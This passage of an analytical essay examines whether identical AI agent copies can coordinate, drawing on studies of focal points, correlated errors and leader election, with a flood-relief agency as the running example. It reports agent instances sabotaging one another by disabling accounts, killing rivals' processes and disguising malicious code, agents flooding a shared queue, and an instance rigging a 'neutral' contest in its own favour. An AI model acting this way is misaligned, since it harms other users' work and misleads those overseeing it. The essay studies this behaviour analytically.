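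Coordinators may also emerge in a group that started without any. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI instances that were meant to work alone organised themselves, and some became coordinators, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

Cursor's newer system gets news to the right agents without a coordinator. An agent that needs to change code others depend on may do so if it leaves a comment explaining why. The compiler then reports an error wherever the project still relies on the old version, and the agent working on that part follows the error to the comment and adapts its own code. The agency could do the same with its route-planning software. When a driver finds the mill bridge closed, the depot would mark it as closed and add a note about the ridge road. Any depot that later planned a trip across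 the bridge would get an error and the note, and the other depots wouldn't have to read anything.

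## What changes when the agents are identical copies

Copies of one model can sometimes coordinate without sending messages, because each can predict what the others will do from what it would do itself. But the same similarity can lead them all to choose the same town. When the copy at one depot finds a bridge closed, it still has to record the closure before copies at other depots can take it into account.

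### Same weights, same context, same random choices

An instance's next step depends on its weights, its context and the random draws that pick its tokens. Instances with the same weights tend to prioritize the same things and reason in the same way. If they also share the same context, they have the same facts and instructions. If the random draws match too, the instances pick the same token even where the model gives one token a 60% chance and another 40%, so they write identical text, apart from the effects of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. The same happens if the software always picks the most likely token, because then there are no random draws.

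| | Same weights or program | Same context | Same random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers with one order | No | Only the order | No |
| Kilobots building a shape | Yes | No | No |
| Depots just after the briefing | Yes | Nearly | No |
| Depots at midday | Yes | Only the briefing | No |
| Copies with one prompt that always pick the likeliest token | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A designer can separately change the weights by adding a second model, the context by giving an instance a name or a role, and the random choices by using a random number generator.

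### Meeting without a message

Suppose two people who can't communicate each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain an idea of the economist Thomas Schelling. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, so people choosing at random would succeed 1% of the time. But people often choose 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called a choice that stands out to everyone a *focal point*.

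Copies of a model are very good at finding focal points. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 models to give open-ended answers, such as naming a letter or a city. When rewarded for matching a partner's answer, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time on average, and two people 31%. Even with no reward for agreeing, every model matched its own copy more often than people matched each other.

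Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed its written reasoning but had little effect on the results. Copies therefore seem to meet mainly because they are alike, and much less because they reason about being alike.

Different options can stand out to models and to people. One question used by Aharon and colleagues offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People who had to guess a partner's choice mostly picked 2000, but models often picked 1979 because it is the only prime number. Picking 1979 for that reason works between copies but not with a human partner. Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then took the first option on the list, which fails if the partner's list is in a different order.

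If two depots lose contact and have to bring their crews together, they will probably both choose the region's only hospital as the meeting place. If the best candidates are instead five similar schools, and each depot's map lists them differently, the depots could easily choose different schools.

### When the task is to spread out

Ballestero and colleagues also rewarded some participants for giving a different answer from their partner. People gave the same answer 4% of the time, while copies of a model did so 27% of the time. The models often recognized that they should pick something obscure, but then picked the same obscure thing. At that rate, each copy in a group of 30 would share its choice with about eight others on average.

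In August 2026, Anthropic reported several cases in which identical agents made similar choices. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another task, agents had to create something impressive and could write to one another first. Over half of them built either compilers that can compile themselves or ray tracers, which draw images by following rays of light. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures.

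In another test, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system by requesting access 30 times a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs, or one in about 20,000. The flooding may not have happened only because the agents were identical, since any agent that gains by asking more often has a reason to do so. In a mixed group, though, some agents would probably have asked less often.

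Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, because their contexts will differ and not all will run on its models. The relief agency's depots are most at risk just after the briefing, or when the same news reaches them all at once.

Stronger models may handle the simplest cases better. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on games in which each instance knew only that the other players ran the same model. Scores could range from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best. A score of 0 matched the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which all players use the same strategy and nobody gains by changing theirs alone. In two-player games that rewarded players for choosing different actions, three small Gemma models scored below −0.5, so they would have done better by choosing at random in the right proportions. Gemini 3.5 Flash and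 GPT-5.6 Luna did far better.

Larger groups were harder. With four to six players in two teams and three possible actions, nearly all the small models scored below zero in nearly every game. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strong models out of the team games because of the cost, so it isn't clear how they would have done.

### Why identical processors can't choose a leader

It may seem that copies could avoid all this by talking first. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that talking isn't always enough. Picture a ring of n processors that exchange messages with their neighbours. They all run the same program, start in the same state and can't make random choices. Their task is to choose a leader, so that exactly one of them ends up declaring itself the leader. No program can guarantee this. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives a short proof:

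1. At the start, all the processors are in the same state.
2. Suppose they are all in the same state at the beginning of some round. Since they run the same program, they all send the same messages, and each receives the same messages as every other.
3. From the same state and the same messages, the program takes them all to the same new state. Step 2 then applies to the next round, and so on without end.
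4. If one processor ever declares itself the leader, all the others do so in the same round. The ring has either n leaders or none.

Faster processors, longer messages and knowing n make no difference. The proof assumes that the processors move in step. In practice, one message may arrive early and break the tie, but no program can rely on that.

Two copies of a language model can fail to divide a task between them if they have the same prompt and always pick the most likely token. For example, each sends the other the message "I'll take the north, you take the south", and each receives the same message. Both then offer to take the south instead, so the task is still not divided.

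In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Itai and Rodeh use random numbers to choose a leader among identical processors in a ring. In each phase, if *a* processors remain, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*. Every candidate sends a token around the ring, and every processor counts the tokens that pass to learn how many candidates there are. If there is one, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they go on to the next phase. If there are none, the processors repeat the phase.

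In a large ring, the first phase produces exactly one candidate 37% of the time, none 37% of the time and several 26% of the time. Finding a leader takes about 2.44 phases on average, however large the ring is. No fixed number of phases is certain to be enough, but the process rarely takes many phases. The processors must know the size of the ring.

The random numbers also have to come from separate sources. Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker (2021), in *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing*, studied processors that may share a source of randomness. Processors that communicate by writing on a common board can eventually choose a leader only if at least one of them has a source to itself. Two processors with the same source stay identical forever, so neither can become the leader. If an agency starts 1,000 such instances from 500 random seeds (the numbers that determine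 all later draws) and uses each seed twice, the theorem rules out a leader. Sources can be shared by accident, and Fraigniaud and colleagues cite a finding that more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same "random" security keys.

A simpler fix is to label each processor with a different number and let the one with the highest number lead. The depots already have different names and locations, so Angluin's theorem doesn't apply to them as long as they use those differences to decide who does what.

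### Thirty copies and a hundred tasks

Random choices and labels both break ties, but not equally well. Suppose 30 copies each pick one of 100 towns to help, without seeing the others' choices. If they all follow the same preference, they cover only one town.

If 30 copies each pick one of 100 towns at random, the probability that no copy picks a given town is 0.99^30, or 74%, so the copies cover about 26 towns. If 18 copies pick the same favourite, as with Anthropic's branch name, and the other 12 choose at random among the rest, all 30 together cover about 12 towns.

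Random choice avoids most duplication, but it ignores what the copies know, so the town in greatest need is as likely as any other to get nobody. Numbered labels can fix this. Each copy ranks the towns by need, then copy 1 takes the first town, copy 2 the second, and so on, so that together they cover the 30 most urgent towns. Being alike is now an advantage, because copies with the same facts will rank the towns in nearly the same order.

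However, the ranking depends on each copy's context. If copy 15 hasn't heard about one of the most urgent towns, every town below it moves up a place on that copy's list. Copy 15 then goes to the same town as copy 16, and the town it should have helped gets nobody. Giving all the copies the same list prevents this.

Where random choice is the only option, software should draw the number, because language models are poor at choosing evenly. Ballestero and colleagues got copies to spread out better by telling them to write a long list of answers and then pick one at random. Raising the *temperature*, which makes a model pick less likely tokens more often, also helped, but it made copies worse at matching each other's answers. Even at extreme temperatures, the models remained better than people at matching and worse at spreading out.

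### Errors that copies share

Copies can also make the same mistake. Suppose n copies each estimate how many hours a dam will hold, and the agency averages their answers. Each answer has an error with variance σ², meaning the average squared error. The errors of any two copies have a correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is

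(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

In the square brackets, the first term comes from the n separate errors and the second from the n(n − 1) ways of pairing one copy's error with another's. The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the copies are worth:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If the copies' errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, 1,000 copies are equivalent to about 3.3 independent judges. Ten copies are already equivalent to 2.7, so the other 990 add very little. Each copy's error can be thought of as a part that all the copies share plus a part of its own. Averaging cancels the separate parts but leaves the shared part, so the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1/ρ.

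The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to votes. It still shows how much a vote's accuracy depends on independence. If the 101 depots in the earlier dam vote were equivalent to only three independent judges, their majority would be right only slightly more often than a single depot.

Correlations around 0.3 are realistic, even for different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

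Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, but some of the questions were ambiguous, so a few of the shared answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. Other tasks give similar figures, though. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) finds a correlation of about 0.52 among five models, which makes them equivalent to 1.6 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses 21 judges to check product labels for online shops, finds a correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models from different families.

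None of these figures is for exact copies with the same prompt. The closest is the 0.53 within families, and at that level any number of instances is equivalent to at most 1.9 independent judges. Better models alone should not be expected to solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong, although they are wrong less often.

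### Varied prompts, mixed models and assigned roles

The easiest way to make copies behave differently is to give each one a different prompt. This helps them spread out: instances agreed less often when Ballestero and colleagues assigned them different personas. Different prompts seem to be much less effective at reducing shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, changing the judges' prompt helped less than changing their model family. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) had eight copies vote on each of 50 competition problems in mathematics. They solved 39.3 problems on average when all eight had the same prompt. With three mixtures of prompts, which included strategies such as working backwards, they solved 40, 40 and 38, which is within the normal variation between runs.

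Nitarach also cites an analysis by the competition hosts in which at least one of 20 attempts was right on about 45.5 problems. In his own runs, voting solved at most 42. Some right answers therefore lose the vote, and a way to check answers would raise the score more than varying the prompts further.

Mixing models changes the weights, which is where many shared errors presumably come from, but the benefit can be small. The chance that two checkers both accept a false report is

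p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are their separate chances of accepting it. If each accepts 10% of false reports and the correlation is 0.36, both accept 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each checker's error rate to 7% reduces it to 2.8%.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found this pattern in 15 models by reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. Judgements had a correlation of 0.26 in pairs from different families and 0.36 in pairs from the same family. Yet both models in a mixed pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the judgements, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. An agency that replaces a good checker with a weaker one for variety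 may therefore accept more false claims.

Using a mix of models also loses some of the benefits of identical copies. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of different models agreed less often than pairs of the same model in every condition, including when the aim was to meet. Different models may also have learned conflicting conventions.

Assigned roles change each copy's context but not its weights. A role has to be specific enough to tell two copies apart. "You supply Northfield" does this, but "help where you are needed" can be given to every copy and leaves them identical. Specific roles prevent duplicated work with almost no overhead, but they don't remove a shared blind spot, so two agents running depots for different towns can still misread the same flood warning in the same way.

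Roles help more against shared errors if they give the instances different evidence. For example, one instance could read the river gauge while another asks the engineer at the dam. They might still draw the same wrong conclusion, but a broken gauge would no longer mislead them both.

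## The argument that AI copies escape the dilemma, premise by premise

Identical copies are good at meeting and, once labelled, at dividing up a list. Several writers have made the much stronger claim that an organisation of copies would lack most of the problems that force human organisations to choose between a director and local judgement.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed advantages of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The economist Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, described a whole society of *ems*, software emulations of human brains that can run at different speeds and make copies of themselves. Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* applies similar ideas to companies. None of the three sets out a formal argument, but together they supply five premises:

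- *Copies share a goal.* Bostrom calls a group of nearly identical programs with one goal a "copy clan", and expects it to avoid the inefficiencies of human groups whose members want different things.
- *A copy can infer what the director would order.* Patel imagines a company that runs as "the product of a single mind". In Hanson's world, the copies of one person know each other very well.
- *Copies exchange knowledge quickly and almost completely.* Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".
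- *The director can itself be copied.* The attention of an AI chief executive is "capped only by the number of TPUs" it runs on, Patel writes. (TPUs are Google's AI chips.)
- *Copies obey without self-interest.* Patel sees "no principal-agent problem", the economists' term for what goes wrong when people hired to serve someone else's interests serve their own.

If all five premises were true without exception, a depot that found its bridge closed would already know what the other depots knew. It could work out what the director would order and do it without waiting. Any instance could replace a lost director. The depots' actions would also fit together, because the same reasoning from the same facts would give every depot the same plan.

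### One model with three sets of instructions

A shared goal would certainly save a lot of trouble. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that a firm whose AI workers all served its chief executive would avoid almost all the costs of people wanting different things, such as monitoring staff. In the comments, Dai adds that copies with the same values could simply ask one another for honest information. People often can't, because a buyer asked what a product is worth to them has a reason to name a low figure.

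But an instance's goals depend on its instructions as well as its weights. Anthropic tested this in 2026, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. In each episode, three instances of one model had instructions to translate the same Python program, each into a different language. The instances started out unaware of each other. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched each one for four hours.

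With every model, the instances soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they turned to sabotage. They disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that kept shutting down their rivals' programs. Some disguised their malicious code as another instance's work.

Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three instances accepted. Some of these truces came only after one instance locked the others out and then let them back in. In many of the runs that ended well, the instances apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in.

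A defender of the premise can fairly reply that these instances weren't a copy clan in Bostrom's sense, because Anthropic had deliberately given them different goals. A relief agency can check its briefings for contradictory goals like these. Milder conflicts are harder to rule out, since each depot's instructions will put its own towns first. The Mythos 5 result suggests that newer models are better at ending such conflicts, but Anthropic found that more capable models didn't reliably cooperate more. Its strongest models could also lock out their rivals sooner.

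Copies that really do share a goal can still coordinate badly. Dai quotes Hanson's remark that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai's essay lists bad equilibria, in which nobody can do better by changing their behaviour alone, among the costs that shared values would remove. Yet two flood crews with exactly the same goal can be stuck in such an equilibrium if each follows its own reading when both should go to the likelier site. To avoid this, they need to agree on a better rule beforehand.

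The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a related objection in the same discussion. His aims hadn't conflicted with those of the large companies he had worked for, but their plans were too large and complicated for him to understand easily. He thought explaining a full plan could take a lot of effort even among loyal AIs. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* gives the example of a car dealership whose salespeople don't know which cars the marketing department has advertised, because the two groups seldom talk and not because anyone is hiding anything.

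Dai replied that a firm with loyal workers could let each division run like a separate company, under a chief executive who looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. This persuaded Shah that conflicts of interest are the larger problem. Dai's arrangement may well be a good way to run a firm of AIs, but it is local autonomy with occasional central command. The chief executive still has to find out when to intervene, and the divisions still act without knowing everything the others are doing.

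### Working out an order that hasn't arrived

An instance with the director's entire context could write the same order as the director, apart from random differences in wording and reasoning. Copies come close to this when they all have the same facts, as the Gemma instances did when they resolved 99% of conflicts the same way. The instance at each depot could therefore work out many routine orders itself, such as sending water before blankets to a town whose taps have run dry.

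But a director is most useful when its orders depend on facts that the depot lacks, such as the ambulances' need for the ridge road. A depot that hasn't heard about the ambulances will infer the wrong order through reasoning that looks sound.

Even tiny differences in information can matter. Suppose two depots must set up a joint supply point at a hospital or a school. The result is worth 1 if both choose the hospital, *u* if both choose the school, and nothing if they choose differently. Each depot has its own slightly inaccurate reading of *u*. The obvious rule is to choose the school if the reading is above 1. This works well unless *u* is very close to 1, when one reading may be above 1 and the other below.

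*Buridan's ass in coordination games* proves that no other pair of rules can remove this weak spot if the depots choose independently. As *u* rises from 0 to 2, the first depot's chance of choosing the school changes smoothly, because its readings shift gradually. If the depot usually chooses the hospital when *u* is 0 and the school when *u* is 2, then at some value in between it chooses each half the time. The other depot can then match it only half the time, whatever it does. If the first depot doesn't make this switch, it does badly at one end of the range. Either way, for some value of *u* the pair falls at least half a point short of the best result.

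The depots can usually make the same choice if they share a random number. Suppose both use the same random threshold between 0.9 and 1.1, and each chooses the school if its reading is above the threshold. If their readings differ by at most 0.02, the threshold falls between them, and the depots disagree, at most 10% of the time. When they agree, their choice is at most about a tenth worse than the alternative. The agency can give both depots the same random seed before the flood, although sharing a seed would do harm if they later had to choose different towns.

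Several readers of the proof pointed out that the depots need the random number only if the guarantee must cover every possible *u*. If they know roughly which values are likely, an agreed fixed threshold is usually enough. Copies can therefore infer the director's order quite reliably when the briefing contains the relevant facts and a way to settle close calls. A better model can reason more carefully about the briefing, but it can't infer a bridge closure that nobody has reported to it.

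### Facts that reach the group but don't change its mind

Bostrom suggests that a billion copies could periodically synchronise their databases, so that each knew everything any of them had learned in the past hour. If the roads around each of 1,000 depots change once every four hours, the region has 250 changes an hour. With hourly synchronisation, a depot would be missing about 125 of them on average, and synchronising every ten seconds would reduce that to about a third of one. At 50 tokens per change, each instance would have to read only 12,500 tokens an hour, so the premise is nearly true for short reports in a population of this size.

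This is less true for larger populations and longer messages. If each of a billion copies added one 50-token line an hour, the database would grow by 50 billion tokens every hour. No instance could read all of that. It could search the database, but a search works only if the instance suspects there is something to find.

Bostrom adds that direct memory transfer requires a standard format. Exact copies of a language model share such a format, so one instance can load another's KV cache and continue from the same point. Combining the caches of ten depots is much harder, because the keys and values for each piece of text depend on the text that came before it.

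Patel expects copies to exchange internal representations instead of words. In a footnote, he considers the possibility that words will remain useful because they force the sender to compress what it knows. Anthropic observes that passing on context takes an agent about as much effort as acting on it, so an instance may do better to finish a small job itself than to brief a copy.

Another of Anthropic's tests shows that a group can fail even when sending messages is easy. Four agents discussed two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted on which to choose. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, while the decisive facts were scattered among them.

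Over 400 episodes per model, a majority of the group chose the better option in about 85% of cases with Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose it nearly every time. A coin toss would have picked it half the time, so groups using most of these models did worse than chance after discussion.

To get the right answer, an agent has to recognise that a fact only it knows is important. The others then have to give that fact more weight than their apparent agreement. Human groups often fail at this too. In the relief operation, four depots might all know that the school has the best road access, while only one has heard that its cellar is flooding. If that depot mentions this once and then goes along with the rest, the supplies will end up in a flooded cellar.

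Mythos 5's lead suggests that this weakness shrinks as models improve. The agency could also avoid it by using central command for this one decision and sending all the facts to one instance, if they fit in its context and there is time to collect them. If the depots must decide together, each could post its facts in a shared table before any depot states a preference.

Telling the agents to trust one another more would make them easier to mislead. In another test by Anthropic, a listener chose routes and made similar decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The listener could catch the lies by comparing overlapping reports, but it was not warned that any source might be unreliable. As that rate rose, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy in choosing routes, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Copies in a relief agency have no reason to lie, but one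 that passes on figures from a broken river gauge can mislead the others just as badly.

### Ten directors instead of one

The copies of Patel's AI chief executive would do the work of Google's 30,000 middle managers and even review every change to the company's code. Hanson adds that em managers would run faster than their staff, so each could supervise more of them. This avoids the problem that speeding up everyone equally leaves the director as busy as before.

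Ten copies of a director can answer ten times as many questions about how to load a truck. But if the northern and southern directors promise the same helicopter to different towns, the divergence has moved from the agency's depots to its directors. To prevent this, all 45 pairs of directors would have to stay coordinated. A coordinator would reduce the number of links, but the directors would then be under central command themselves.

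Copies don't automatically agree either. When Berdoz and colleagues gave groups up to 50 rounds to settle on a number, the groups succeeded in 41.6% of the 600 runs without hostile members. The rate fell from 46.6% with four instances to 33.3% with sixteen. Most failed runs ran out of time.

The study's two models were small, with 8 and 14 billion weights. The larger succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%, so current models would probably do much better. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that groups of language model agents can fail to agree even when less than a third of their members are faulty, although a known type of algorithm is certain to work in that case. The directors should therefore let a program settle such questions instead of talking them through. The simplest program adopts the proposal of the lowest-numbered director, which puts that director in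 command of the rest.

What the directors are combining determines how much they have to agree on. If each keeps a list of closed roads, the agency can merge the lists in any order, and a road that appears twice does no harm. Stock figures are almost as easy to combine, as long as nobody counts a depot twice. Promises are harder, because two directors can each assign eight of the agency's ten helicopters, and the conflict shows only when someone combines their lists. If the agency gave each director five helicopters in advance, neither would need to consult the other, but one might run out while the other had some idle.

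How the agency divides the region also matters. Suppose 900 depots form a square grid, 30 on each side, and each has to coordinate only with its immediate neighbours. If nine directors each take a block of ten by ten, 120 of the 1,740 neighbouring pairs, or 7%, have different directors. If the agency assigns depots at random, about 89% of the pairs do.

Some work can't be divided cleanly. Mieczkowski and colleagues included programming tasks in which 16 of the 20 jobs depended on one another. Even when a program assigned the jobs beforehand, teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent on average and were only 1.13 times as fast. Copying the director thus works best where the parts of a task are largely independent, which is also where local autonomy causes the least divergence.

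### Obedience can start a fight

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives the most detailed reason to expect obedient copies. An organisation could test an emulation's loyalties thoroughly, save it in that state and make as many copies as it needed. It would let each copy work for a short period, then replace it with a fresh one before experience could change that copy's values. Operators of language models can already do something similar by ending an instance and starting another from the same briefing.

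The replacement also lacks whatever its predecessor had learned. If a depot gets a fresh instance every hour, each one starts without the information that the bridge has failed. Shulman suggests saving a new state once a copy has learned what it needs for a task. That preserves the knowledge, along with any change in values that came with it. Handover notes are less likely to pass on such a change, but they leave out some of what the copy learned.

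Obedience can cause conflict even without self-interest. In Anthropic's test with three instances and three languages, each instance was trying to carry out its orders, and they fought because they pursued those orders too single-mindedly. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the instances settled the conflict with a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned what their own users had asked for. The contest wasn't entirely impartial, since the instance working in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

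A depot that gives way to its neighbour like this may be doing the right thing, but the director needs to know, or it will keep planning as if the depot were following its orders. Loyal copies therefore still need the judgement that armies call disciplined initiative, which includes reporting when they depart from the plan.

Copies' loyalty to one another is also different from loyalty to the organisation. Hanson expects ems to trust their fellow copies more than people trust their families, so he thinks em firms would need strong rules against nepotism. Patel thinks the principal-agent problem would return in a worse form between the AIs that run a company and its shareholders, because the AIs would know everything about the company and the shareholders would know roughly nothing.

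### Better terms, but no escape

The obedience premise is the most secure of the five if it means only that instances have no careers or rivalries to protect. Copies also share a goal if their instructions are consistent. The other three premises hold only for some tasks. Copies can infer an order if they have the facts behind it, exchange knowledge well if it fits in short reports, and divide the director's work among themselves if the decisions involved are mostly separate.

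Newer models are clearly better at resolving conflicts and using scattered facts, and probably at reaching agreement. They can't make a job easier to divide or use information that nobody has given them.

The premises also fit together less well than they seem. Patel expects many of the copies to be specialised versions of the central AI, and Hanson expects em teams to combine different sources of information and styles of thinking. Such teams may do better work than a thousand identical copies. But the more the members differ, the less each can rely on its own reasoning to predict what the director or a colleague will do.

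To escape the dilemma, copies would have to act immediately and still have their actions fit together, however little each knew about the others' situation, and they can't do this. When the two flood crews act on their own readings, both reach the right site 64% of the time, and this figure depends on how accurate the readings are, whoever takes them.

Copies can greatly reduce the loss from waiting to coordinate. If the need moves between the two sites once every four hours on average, human crews that take an hour to compare readings and agree on a site succeed about 68% of the time. Two instances that do this in seconds succeed almost 80% of the time, as long as their crews can also set off at once. If the flood cuts the link between the instances, their success rate falls back to 64%.
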